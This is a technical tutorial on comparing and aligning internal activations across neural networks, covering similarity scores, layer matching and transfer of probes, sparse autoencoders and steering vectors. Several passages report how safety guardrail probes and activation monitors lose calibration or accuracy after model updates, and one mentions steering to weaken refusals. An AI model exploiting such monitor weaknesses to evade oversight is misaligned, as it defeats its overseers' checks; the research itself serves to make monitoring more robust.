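# Aligning internal representations across neural networks: measuring similarity and transferring features

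## What is being compared: activations, features and coordinate systems

Two neural networks trained separately can learn much the same information about the world but represent it with quite different numbers. Representation alignment studies how those numbers relate. Some of this work measures how similar two networks are internally, and some builds a translation between them so that a tool made for one also works in the other. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier when comparing brain areas, individuals and species. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adopted their idea of comparing which inputs each system treats as similar.

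### Activations, the residual stream and features

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list it produces for a given input is its activation, or hidden state, and the length of that list is the layer's width. The activations of a layer of width $d$ on $n$ inputs form an $n \times d$ matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit (neuron). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at a layer as this matrix. Most comparison methods start from two such matrices, one per model, whose rows come from the same inputs.

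Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it. The vector after a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far (Sadeghi and Becker, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026).

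A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a review being positive or a word being French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so one direction seems to represent gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are.

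The strong version looks false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the results depend heavily on how one defines the feature. For example, in a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, linear detectors for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while detectors for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Methods that transfer features between models need only the weak version to hold, and only for the features they transfer.

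### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a linear function of the activation $h$ whose score, $h \cdot w + b$, is high when some concept is present. Adding a threshold on the score turns the probe into a detector. A steering vector is a direction added to the activation during a run to push the model's output towards a concept. It is usually computed as the mean activation on texts that show the concept minus the mean activation on texts that do not.

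Both are arrays of $d$ numbers, and people often use one in place of the other. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice on three instruction-tuned models from different families. In all three, the direction that best detected truthfulness was different from the one that best steered it, and the same was true for sentiment.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many features at once, without labels. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than $d$. In the notation of Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the encoder computes the feature activations

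$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = f(x)\,W_d + b_d = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,W_{d,i} + b_d .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity whose outputs are never negative, and training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Each column of $W_e$ is the direction along which the SAE detects a feature, and the matching row of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to reuse an existing one.

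### Why the raw coordinates do not match

The simplest obstacle to comparing activations is that layers can differ in width, and a vector of 768 numbers cannot be subtracted from one of 1,024. Equal widths do not help much, because training determines a layer's coordinate system largely by chance.

Suppose that activations $X$ feed into a layer that computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$. If we replace $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the output stays the same because $XA \cdot A^{-1}W = XW$. For example, an activation $(3, 1)$ and next-layer weights $(2, 1)$ have the product $6 + 1 = 7$. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives $(-1, 3)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which changes every number in the activation, but the product is still $1 + 6 = 7$. So there is no reason to expect the fifth unit of one network to correspond to the fifth unit of another, even if the two share an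 architecture and a training set.

How much of this freedom a real network has depends on the place. The next layer can undo any invertible matrix, but the earlier part of the network must also be able to produce the transformed activations, and a nonlinearity can prevent that. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, work this out part by part:

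- Inside a feed-forward block with the common GELU nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, one may only reorder the units.
- Inside an attention head, the query and key matrices matter only through their product, so any invertible map inserted between them cancels.
- In the residual stream, one may rotate or reflect. A normalisation step divides the vector by its overall size before each block reads it, and rotations and reflections leave that size alone. (A uniform rescaling of the whole stream cancels too, because the normalisation removes it.)

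*SliceGPT* (2024) states as a theorem that a transformer computes the same function if you rotate everything its blocks write to the residual stream and undo the rotation wherever a block reads from it.

Some familiar measurements lose their meaning as a result. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the angle between two key vectors inside an attention head can change while the model's outputs stay fixed. The angle is therefore a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. The rotary position encodings in many current models limit the ways key vectors can change without affecting the outputs, but they don't rule out all such changes.

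In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

In large trained transformers, however, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights. When they trained a model with a different random rotation at every read and write, it learned equally well and the outliers almost disappeared. A method that ignores rotations therefore discards something real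 about a trained network, though probably nothing that its performance depends on.

### What a comparison may ignore

Any comparison has to treat some differences between two models as mere changes of description and the rest as real. Klabunde and colleagues set out the usual choices, and Yao and colleagues work out which quantities survive each. From narrow to broad, with each row including the ones above it:

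| Difference to ignore | Change to the activations | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | $XP$, with $P$ a reordering | The values of each single unit | Matching neurons one to one |
| Rotation or reflection | $XQ$, with $Q^{\top}Q = I$ | Lengths, distances, angles | Procrustes distance |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $sXQ$, with $s > 0$ | Angles, ratios of distances, which inputs are nearest | Centered kernel alignment, mutual nearest neighbours |
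| Any invertible linear map | $XA$ | Rank, subspaces, what a linear probe can read | Canonical correlation analysis |
| Any invertible nonlinear map | $g(X)$ | Which inputs the layer tells apart | None in common use |

Any of these can include a constant offset, which many methods remove by first subtracting the mean activation. A matrix multiplication plus an offset is called an affine map.

A similarity score that ignores too few transformations makes equivalent networks look different, while one that ignores too many makes unrelated networks look the same. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the second problem arises for invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, then some invertible matrix maps them exactly onto any other linearly independent set of the same size and width. A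 score that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore treat the two sets as identical, even if the second is random numbers. This situation is common because language-model layers have thousands of units and researchers often use only a few hundred prompts.

A match in the nonlinear row is even less informative. If model A gives every input a different activation, some map can recover the input from A's activation and then run model B on it. That map fits perfectly, but the fit shows only that A's activation still identifies the input.

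Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map. Earlier researchers had favoured ignoring all such maps because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps affect training, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components (their directions of greatest variation), and a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot detect that similarity. Ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling seems a sensible default for the residual stream, where the architecture leaves those same transformations undetermined.

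Treating representations as equivalent up to rotation is not always appropriate. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", where a rotation would defeat the purpose of the embedding. Rotation is also a problem for SAE features, because each feature is supposed to have its own meaning, even though their order is arbitrary. Allowing a broad class of transformations is less risky when building a map between representations than when computing a similarity score, because one can test the map on held-out inputs.

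The choice also matters for distinguishing probes from steering vectors. If activations change from $h$ to $hA$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $vA$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-1}w$ to give the same scores. The two rules agree when $A$ is a rotation or reflection, but not for a general linear map. Someone who uses a probe's weights as a steering vector is therefore assuming a particular geometry, usually without saying so.

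### Two questions: how alike, and can it be carried across?

Diagnostic methods measure how alike representations are and produce a finding, such as a similarity score or a list of shared features. Constructive methods transfer an object, such as a probe, steering vector or SAE, from one network to another, and produce either a map between the representations or the transferred object itself.

To detect whether one language model is a modified copy of another, several methods run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar. These methods treat a high score as evidence of copying. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested one such method, REEF, which takes a score below 0.5 as a sign that two models are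 unrelated. They scored every pair among 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.718. No unrelated pair scored below 0.5, so the cut-off would not have identified any of them as unrelated.

Correcting a known bias in CKA lowered the averages to 0.801 and 0.646, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b have the same developer and may share much of their training data, so calling them "unrelated" is questionable. The overall averages are harder to explain this way, and a developer who relied on them in a dispute could wrongly accuse a competitor of theft.

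A safety probe illustrates the constructive question. A company trains a probe on its model's activations, sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, and later updates the model without changing the probe. The company has transferred the probe from the old model (the source) to the new one (the target) and assumed that no map is necessary. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this assumption in 18 before-and-after comparisons of public models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of them, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which left the guardrail more permissive than intended.

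The usual quality measure, AUROC, did not reveal the problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in these 18 comparisons. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold.

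Some updates damage the ranking as well. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points (out of 100) after small fine-tuning runs that taught Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. In the 2,520 test cases of *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) did little harm, fine-tuning often did a good deal, and monitors for private information were the most fragile. The updated model may still encode the relevant distinction even though the old probe no longer detects it reliably.

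Researchers can use model stitching and crosscoders either to measure similarity or to transfer features. Model stitching feeds one network's early-layer output, through a small fitted map, into another network's later layers. If the combined network performs well, the two have compatible representations at that point. Chen and colleagues fit affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger language models and treat the performance of the stitched models as evidence of similarity. They then use the same maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, with one shared set of feature activations. Researchers can count the features that both models share, or use a shared feature's direction in each model to translate that feature from one model to the other.

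### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the subject prominent. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". Convergence here means that the networks increasingly represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, so the hypothesis concerns relations among activations, not their coordinates.

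Yao and colleagues object that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis doesn't specify which differences between two models should count, and that whether it is true depends on which ones do. Later versions differ on this point. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defend a narrower claim about which inputs are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that researchers disagree about convergence because they use different criteria for alignment.

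## Collecting paired activations and deciding which layers correspond

Measuring the similarity of two models and building a map between them both start with paired activations, which are two matrices, one per model, whose matching rows come from the same piece of input. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because badly paired data still produces a score or a fitted map.

### Choosing the inputs

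Most work on language models uses general web text. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on the first 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They used up to 512 tokens from each sample, which gives up to 92 million pairs of activations, but only 128 for the Gemma models, to save compute. A similarity score has no parameters to fit, so it needs far less data. Wolfram and Schein (2025) used 2,048 texts from the same collection in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*.

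The inputs used to fit a map should resemble those it will later be applied to. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text, which contains no chat formatting, and left out all special tokens. When they used a map between two chat models to transfer steering vectors for following instructions, the results were weak. They suspect this is because the fitting data lacked the markers that open and close a chat turn, which come just before the position where they computed the vectors. But some of the vectors also came from only about ten examples. A map fitted on general text can also fit poorly on text about the concept being transferred.

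For vision models the inputs are images. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers usually pair each image with its caption.

### Matching token positions

Two models' activations match position by position if the models share a tokenizer. Otherwise, the same sentence may become nine tokens in one model and eleven in the other.

The simplest solution is to keep only the last token of each text. In a model that reads from left to right, only this position has access to the whole text. However, each text then yields a single pair, and the result can depend on how the text ends. Wolfram and Schein took a web page about training for ice climbing and found the ten other texts nearest to it in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and the ten nearest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Seven texts were in both lists. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation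 to follow someone on Twitter.

Matching by character offset keeps more positions. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits "The cat unlocked" into "The", " cat", " unlock" and "ed", and another's splits it into "The", " cat", " un" and "locked". The first model's tokens end at characters 3, 7, 14 and 16, and the second's at 3, 7, 10 and 16. At 3, 7 and 16 both models have processed the same text, so we keep those positions and drop the others. Alternatively, we can average each model's activations over the tokens of each word. This gives one pair per word but mixes in positions where a model has processed only part of the word.

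Neither method removes the difference completely. The residual stream starts from the embedding of the current token, which at character 16 is "ed" in one model and "locked" in the other, so the mismatch is probably worst in the early layers.

### Centring, scaling and very large dimensions

The next step is usually to subtract the mean activation, because activations in large transformers have a few very large coordinates. For example, activations might have 1,000 coordinates, of which three always equal 20 and the others are +1 or −1 at random. Two such vectors have only the three constants in common, but their cosine similarity is about $1200/2197 \approx 0.55$. Subtracting the mean removes the constants and reduces the similarity to about zero.

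Centring does not help if the large coordinates vary. If the three switch between +20 and −20 from input to input, they account for 55% of the total variance and largely determine which inputs are neighbours. A map that predicted these three perfectly, and the other 997 no better than their means, would still explain 55% of the variance.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives them all equal weight. It also makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so a rotation changes it, and it amplifies coordinates that hardly vary. It is safer to compute the result with and without the largest coordinates and report both.

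A milder option is to rescale each layer as a whole. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents MATCHA, a method that maps all of one model's layers to all of another's and rescales each layer using a single mean and standard deviation. This stops layers with large activations from dominating the training, but it leaves the imbalance within each layer unchanged.

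The choice of units can reverse a comparison of mapping errors. When MATCHA maps from Llama-3.2-1B, its mean squared error in the original units is 0.071 with Llama-3.2-3B as the target and 7.8 with Gemma-2-2B. In the rescaled units, the validation errors are 0.174 and 0.093, respectively, so Gemma looks like the easier target.

The preprocessing must also suit whatever is being transferred. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on unnormalised activations. They trained their own SAEs because the public ones for GPT-2 take normalised activations as input, which makes the transfer harder.

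### Holding out data

The fitting and test data should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens in the same text have related activations. Chen and colleagues tested on the 1,000 samples that followed their fitting data. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), a study of steering within single models, went further by taking its language directions from United Nations documents and its evaluation prompts from a translation benchmark. Any means and scales should be computed from the fitting data alone.

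Held-out data matter most when there are fewer examples than units in the source layer, since a linear map can then usually fit the examples exactly and still fail on new ones. This probably explains the high test error of one baseline in Sudakov and colleagues' experiments, which fitted a separate linear regression for each pair of layers on about a thousand prompts. Its error was 49.5 when mapping from Llama-3.2-1B, whose layers have 2,048 units, to Qwen2.5-3B. The error was 0.72 for MATCHA, which shares one projection among all layers and stops training early.

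### Ways of pairing layers

Models differ in depth, so layer 10 of one need not correspond to layer 10 of another. The most common rule pairs layers at equal relative depth. If the source model A has $L_A$ layers and the target model B has $L_B$, target layer $\ell_B$ gets the source layer

$$\ell_A = \left\lfloor \frac{L_A}{L_B}\,\ell_B \right\rfloor .$$

With 28 source layers and 16 target layers, target layer 8 gets source layer 14.

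Wolfram and Schein provide the best evidence for this rule. They compared every layer of 24 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with every layer of the others, counting how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours two layers shared. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths tended to share more neighbours than other layers, and the pattern was statistically significant. For the ice-climbing page, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common, but layer 30 shared six of its ten with layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, so the overlap isn't just a matter of obvious neighbours common to all layers.

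The rule is only approximate. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 31% of the way through the model, agreed well with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which is 48% of the way through. Some earlier studies using other similarity measures did not find the pattern, and Wolfram and Schein do not claim that their measure is the correct one.

Another rule pairs layers by counting back from the output, last with last, second-to-last with second-to-last, and so on. With 28 source layers and 16 target layers, target layer 1 is paired with source layer 13, and the first 12 source layers go unused. The rule is consistent with the finding that linear maps between model families work best near the output, but it fails when the source has fewer layers than the target.

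Another way to match layers is to measure the similarity of many pairs and choose the most similar. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score, which measures how strongly two sets of activations correlate after linear transformations. For Gemma-2-2B and 9B, the matched layers were at nearly equal relative depths (77% and 79%). The depths differed more for GPT-2 small (50%) and medium (42%), and for Pythia-70M (50%) and 160M (33%). In Pythia-160M, the equal-depth rule would have picked layer 6 instead of layer 4.

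A 16-layer and a 28-layer model have 448 possible layer pairs. When a search picks the best match among them, the winning score is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of 448 noisy scores. The final score should therefore come from data not used in the search.

The most similar layer may also be the wrong one for the purpose. In Srivastav's experiments on seven models, the layers where steering changed the output language varied with the model family, the language pair and the direction of the switch. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17–23, while switching from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range.

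### MATCHA: learning the correspondence

All these rules match each target layer to a single source layer. MATCHA instead learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer, and these contributions can vary with the input. It uses a layer map to mix the source layers and a feature map to convert the mixture into the target's coordinates.

For one prompt, let $X_A$ be the $L_A \times d_A$ matrix of last-token activations at every layer of the source. The layer map is

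$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(X_A W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{r}}\right),$$

where $Q$ contains a learned vector of length $r$ for each target layer and $W_K$ is a learned matrix that turns each source activation into a vector of the same length. The softmax makes every row of $\alpha$ positive with a sum of 1. Target layer 8 might, for example, draw 20% from source layer 13, 50% from layer 14 and 30% from layer 15. The feature map then computes

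$$Z = \alpha X_A W, \qquad \hat{X}_B = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z),$$

where $W$ is a learned projection to the target's width and $\mathrm{FF}$ is a small two-layer network. Both are the same for all layers. Training minimises the mean squared difference between $\hat{X}_B$ and the target's real activations.

Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from LIMA, a varied instruction dataset with 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts.

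The main test is retrieval. Recall@1 is the share of test prompts for which the target's real activation is the one nearest to the mapped activation. Precision@1 is the share for which the mapped activation is the one nearest to the real activation. Guessing would succeed about once in 300 tries. The relative-depth baseline uses the same feature map and training procedure as MATCHA and differs only in having a fixed layer map.

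| Source and target | Recall@1, relative depth | Recall@1, MATCHA | Precision@1, relative depth | Precision@1, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of layers (6 pairs) | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.968 |
| Deeper source, shallower target (18 pairs) | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.918 | 0.958 |
| Shallower source, deeper target (18 pairs) | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.856 | 0.962 |

The gains were largest between model families. They were much smaller, at 0.008 to 0.014, on a score based on the target model's next-token predictions. Tuning may also account for part of the advantage, since Sudakov and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for MATCHA and only six for relative depth.

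The learned layer maps mostly match layers at the same relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When Sudakov and colleagues restricted each target layer to its single strongest source layer, retrieval was substantially worse, and keeping the top few layers was still worse than keeping them all. This is weaker evidence that several source layers are needed if the feature map, which was trained on mixtures of layers, was not retrained for the restricted version. The relative-depth baseline was trained with one counterpart per layer from the start, so its result in the table is a fairer measure of how much retrieval suffers with a single counterpart.

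The evidence is less clear that the correspondence needs to change with the input. Two variants that learned one fixed layer map did worse on average. But when Sudakov and colleagues replaced the trained MATCHA's layer map with its average over validation prompts, this version had the best Precision@1 in 21 of the 42 pairs, against 19 for the full method. The averaged version failed badly in some pairs, though, especially with Gemma as the target, so the full method is more reliable.

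Sudakov and colleagues also transferred probes for hallucination. They trained linear probes to detect whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. To use a probe on a different model, they mapped that model's activations into the space of the model where they had trained the probe. The activations therefore travel in the opposite direction to the probe. The average AUROC scores were:

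| Probe carried | Relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Between models of equal depth | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| From a shallower to a deeper model | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| From a deeper to a shallower model | 0.664 | 0.693 |

Chance is 0.5, so these scores are modest. Without a native baseline, they rank the maps but don't show how much performance the probes lost in transfer. The ranking also varies a lot between pairs. Among eleven methods and variants, MATCHA came first in nine of the 42 pairs, while a version that drops the $\mathrm{FF}$ network, leaving a purely linear feature map, came first in eleven. A baseline based on optimal transport, which matches layers and features softly, had a Recall@1 of only 0.03 to 0.04, but its probes scored 0.639 to 0.652, almost as well as relative depth. A probe can evidently transfer without good retrieval. In a steering test on weakening refusals, MATCHA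 again did best on average.

For a single pair of layers, relative depth is a reasonable first guess, and trying the neighbouring layers too takes little extra work. A learned layer map seems most worthwhile when the models come from different families or differ in depth, and when all the source layers are available at the time of use.

### What to record

Others can judge a comparison only if they know how its authors collected the data. A report should state:

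- the exact model versions, and whether each is a base or a chat model
- the corpus, the number of texts and of paired positions, and any chat formatting
- the rule for matching tokens, and the share of positions it discarded
- where in the layer the activations come from (the residual stream before layer 11 is the same vector as the one after layer 10)
- the centring and scaling, and the size of the largest coordinates
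- how the authors split the data, and which part they used to choose layers and settings
- the rule for pairing layers, with scores for the neighbouring pairs
- the same result with the pairing shuffled, as a null baseline

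## Scoring how similar two models' activations are

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the paired activations of models A and B on $n$ inputs, with the means subtracted. A similarity score turns these two matrices into one number. Some scores compare directions in the two spaces, some compare distances between inputs, and some compare only which inputs are neighbours.

### Five common scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts by finding one direction in each space such that the inputs' coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The canonical correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ are the singular values of

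$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two models' activations and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between them. The usual score is the mean of the $\rho_i$. The inverse square roots bring every direction to the same variance, so CCA ignores any invertible linear map. They also give a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the largest one. SVCCA reduces this problem by keeping only the leading principal components of each model before applying CCA. A linear map that changes which directions are large can then change the score.

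Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between each model's activations for every pair of inputs. With $n$ inputs, this gives two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and the score is the Spearman rank correlation between them. The score stays the same under any change to the activations that keeps the distances in the same order. Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance are all common choices.

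Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes out of the $n\times n$ matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, which contain the inner product of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, treated as long vectors. It ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. Kernel versions replace the inner product with another measure of similarity, such as one that falls off quickly with distance and so emphasises close pairs.

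The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection of one model onto the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F .$$

It ignores rotation and reflection but not scale, unless one first gives both matrices the same overall size. It also needs equal widths.

The last score, mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), is the average share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common:

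$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A. Changing the distances, even by a lot, doesn't affect the score if these sets stay the same.

### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose model A gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B stretches the first axis threefold, which gives (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both means are already zero, and

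$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Linear CKA is therefore

$$\frac{6^2+2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{18^2+2^2}}=\frac{40}{2.83\times 18.11}\approx 0.78 .$$

Yet a linear map recovers A from B exactly, by dividing B's first coordinate by three. CCA detects this, because its two canonical correlations are $6/\sqrt{2\times 18}=1$ and $2/\sqrt{2\times 2}=1$.

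If model B had rotated the activations instead, then $Y=XQ$ and $X^{\top}Y=2Q$. The squared entries of $2Q$ sum to 8, and $Y^{\top}Y$ equals $X^{\top}X$, so CKA is $8/(\sqrt8\sqrt8)=1$. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Score | Ignores | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.78 |
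| RSA, Euclidean distance | Anything that keeps the order of the distances | 1 | 0 |
| mKNN, $k=2$, Euclidean distance | Anything that keeps the neighbour sets | 1 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation | 0 | 2.83 |

RSA gives 0 here, although CKA gives 0.78, because two changes in distance cancel in the rank correlation. In model A, inputs on the same axis are 2 apart, and inputs on different axes are 1.41 apart. In model B, one of the two same-axis distances is the largest (6) and the other is the smallest (2). With cosine distance, RSA gives 1 instead of 0, because the stretch changes the lengths of these particular activations but not the angles between them. mKNN also rises to 1 if we first scale each activation to unit length, as many studies do. Reproducing a score therefore requires knowing the distance measure and any scaling, as well as the metric.

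These numbers are all correct, because the stretch changes which inputs are close together but leaves all the information linearly available. A low CKA therefore does not by itself mean that a probe or steering vector would fail to transfer.

### Too few inputs for the width

A score means little without knowing what unrelated activations would get. We can find out by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that each activation from model A is paired with B's activation for a random input. Shi and colleagues give the average linear CKA over all shuffles:

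$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a model's principal components. PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. In the four-input example it is 2 for model A and 1.22 for the stretched model B, so the average shuffled CKA is $\sqrt{2.44}/3\approx 0.52$. One shuffle in three gives 0.78 again. A CKA of 0.78 on four inputs is therefore no evidence that the models agree about anything.

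Larger samples have the same problem if the layers are wide. For pure noise spread evenly over $d$ units, the formula gives a chance CKA of about $d/(n+d)$ with $n$ inputs. This is 0.5 when there are as many inputs as units, and 0.8 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers chance CKA, but the number of directions varies between models and layers.

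Width also inflates the scores of related models. Gröger and colleagues consider two models whose activations share a signal, with a true CKA of $\rho^2$. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever $\rho$ is, so a true score of 0.25 can be measured as nearly 1.

The chance level for mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is 0.0098. In the four-input example it is 2/3, so the score of 0.75 is only slightly above chance.

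CKA is inflated because it compares each input with itself. The diagonal entries of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ are squared lengths, so they are positive in both models however the inputs are paired. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. When the pairing is shuffled at random, debiased CKA averages exactly zero, and a typical value is about $\sqrt2/n$ from zero for $n$ inputs, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

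Some authors call this version "unbiased CKA", which is not quite right. It uses unbiased estimates of the three quantities in the formula, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance when one has only a sample of inputs and units. One does exist for a related quantity, the squared Centered Kernel Distance, which replaces the ratio with a difference. If $S(X,Y)$ is the average product of the two models' centred similarities over pairs of inputs, then

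$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=S(X,X)+S(Y,Y)-2\,S(X,Y).$$

The estimator skips every term in which the same input or the same unit appears twice. Its variance is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon=1/M+1/N_A+1/N_B$ for $M$ inputs and $N_A$ and $N_B$ sampled units. The dimension of the input space does not appear in this bound, so complicated inputs such as natural images do not require exponentially more samples.

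The formula also shows where extra data help. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units from each system, $\varepsilon$ is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling the units lowers it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and units, and their tests on image networks and recordings from monkeys support this. This matters most in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the neurons. Someone comparing two language models can read every unit and mostly needs more inputs. Unlike CKA, CKD has the drawback of depending on the overall scale of the activations.

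### Dominance by a few directions

CKA weights each direction by its variance. In the four-input example, the first axis contributes 36 of the 40 in the numerator. CKA would be 0.71 if model B stretched that axis a hundredfold, and it would also be 0.71 if B lost the second axis completely. So you can't tell from the score whether a model represents something faintly or not at all.

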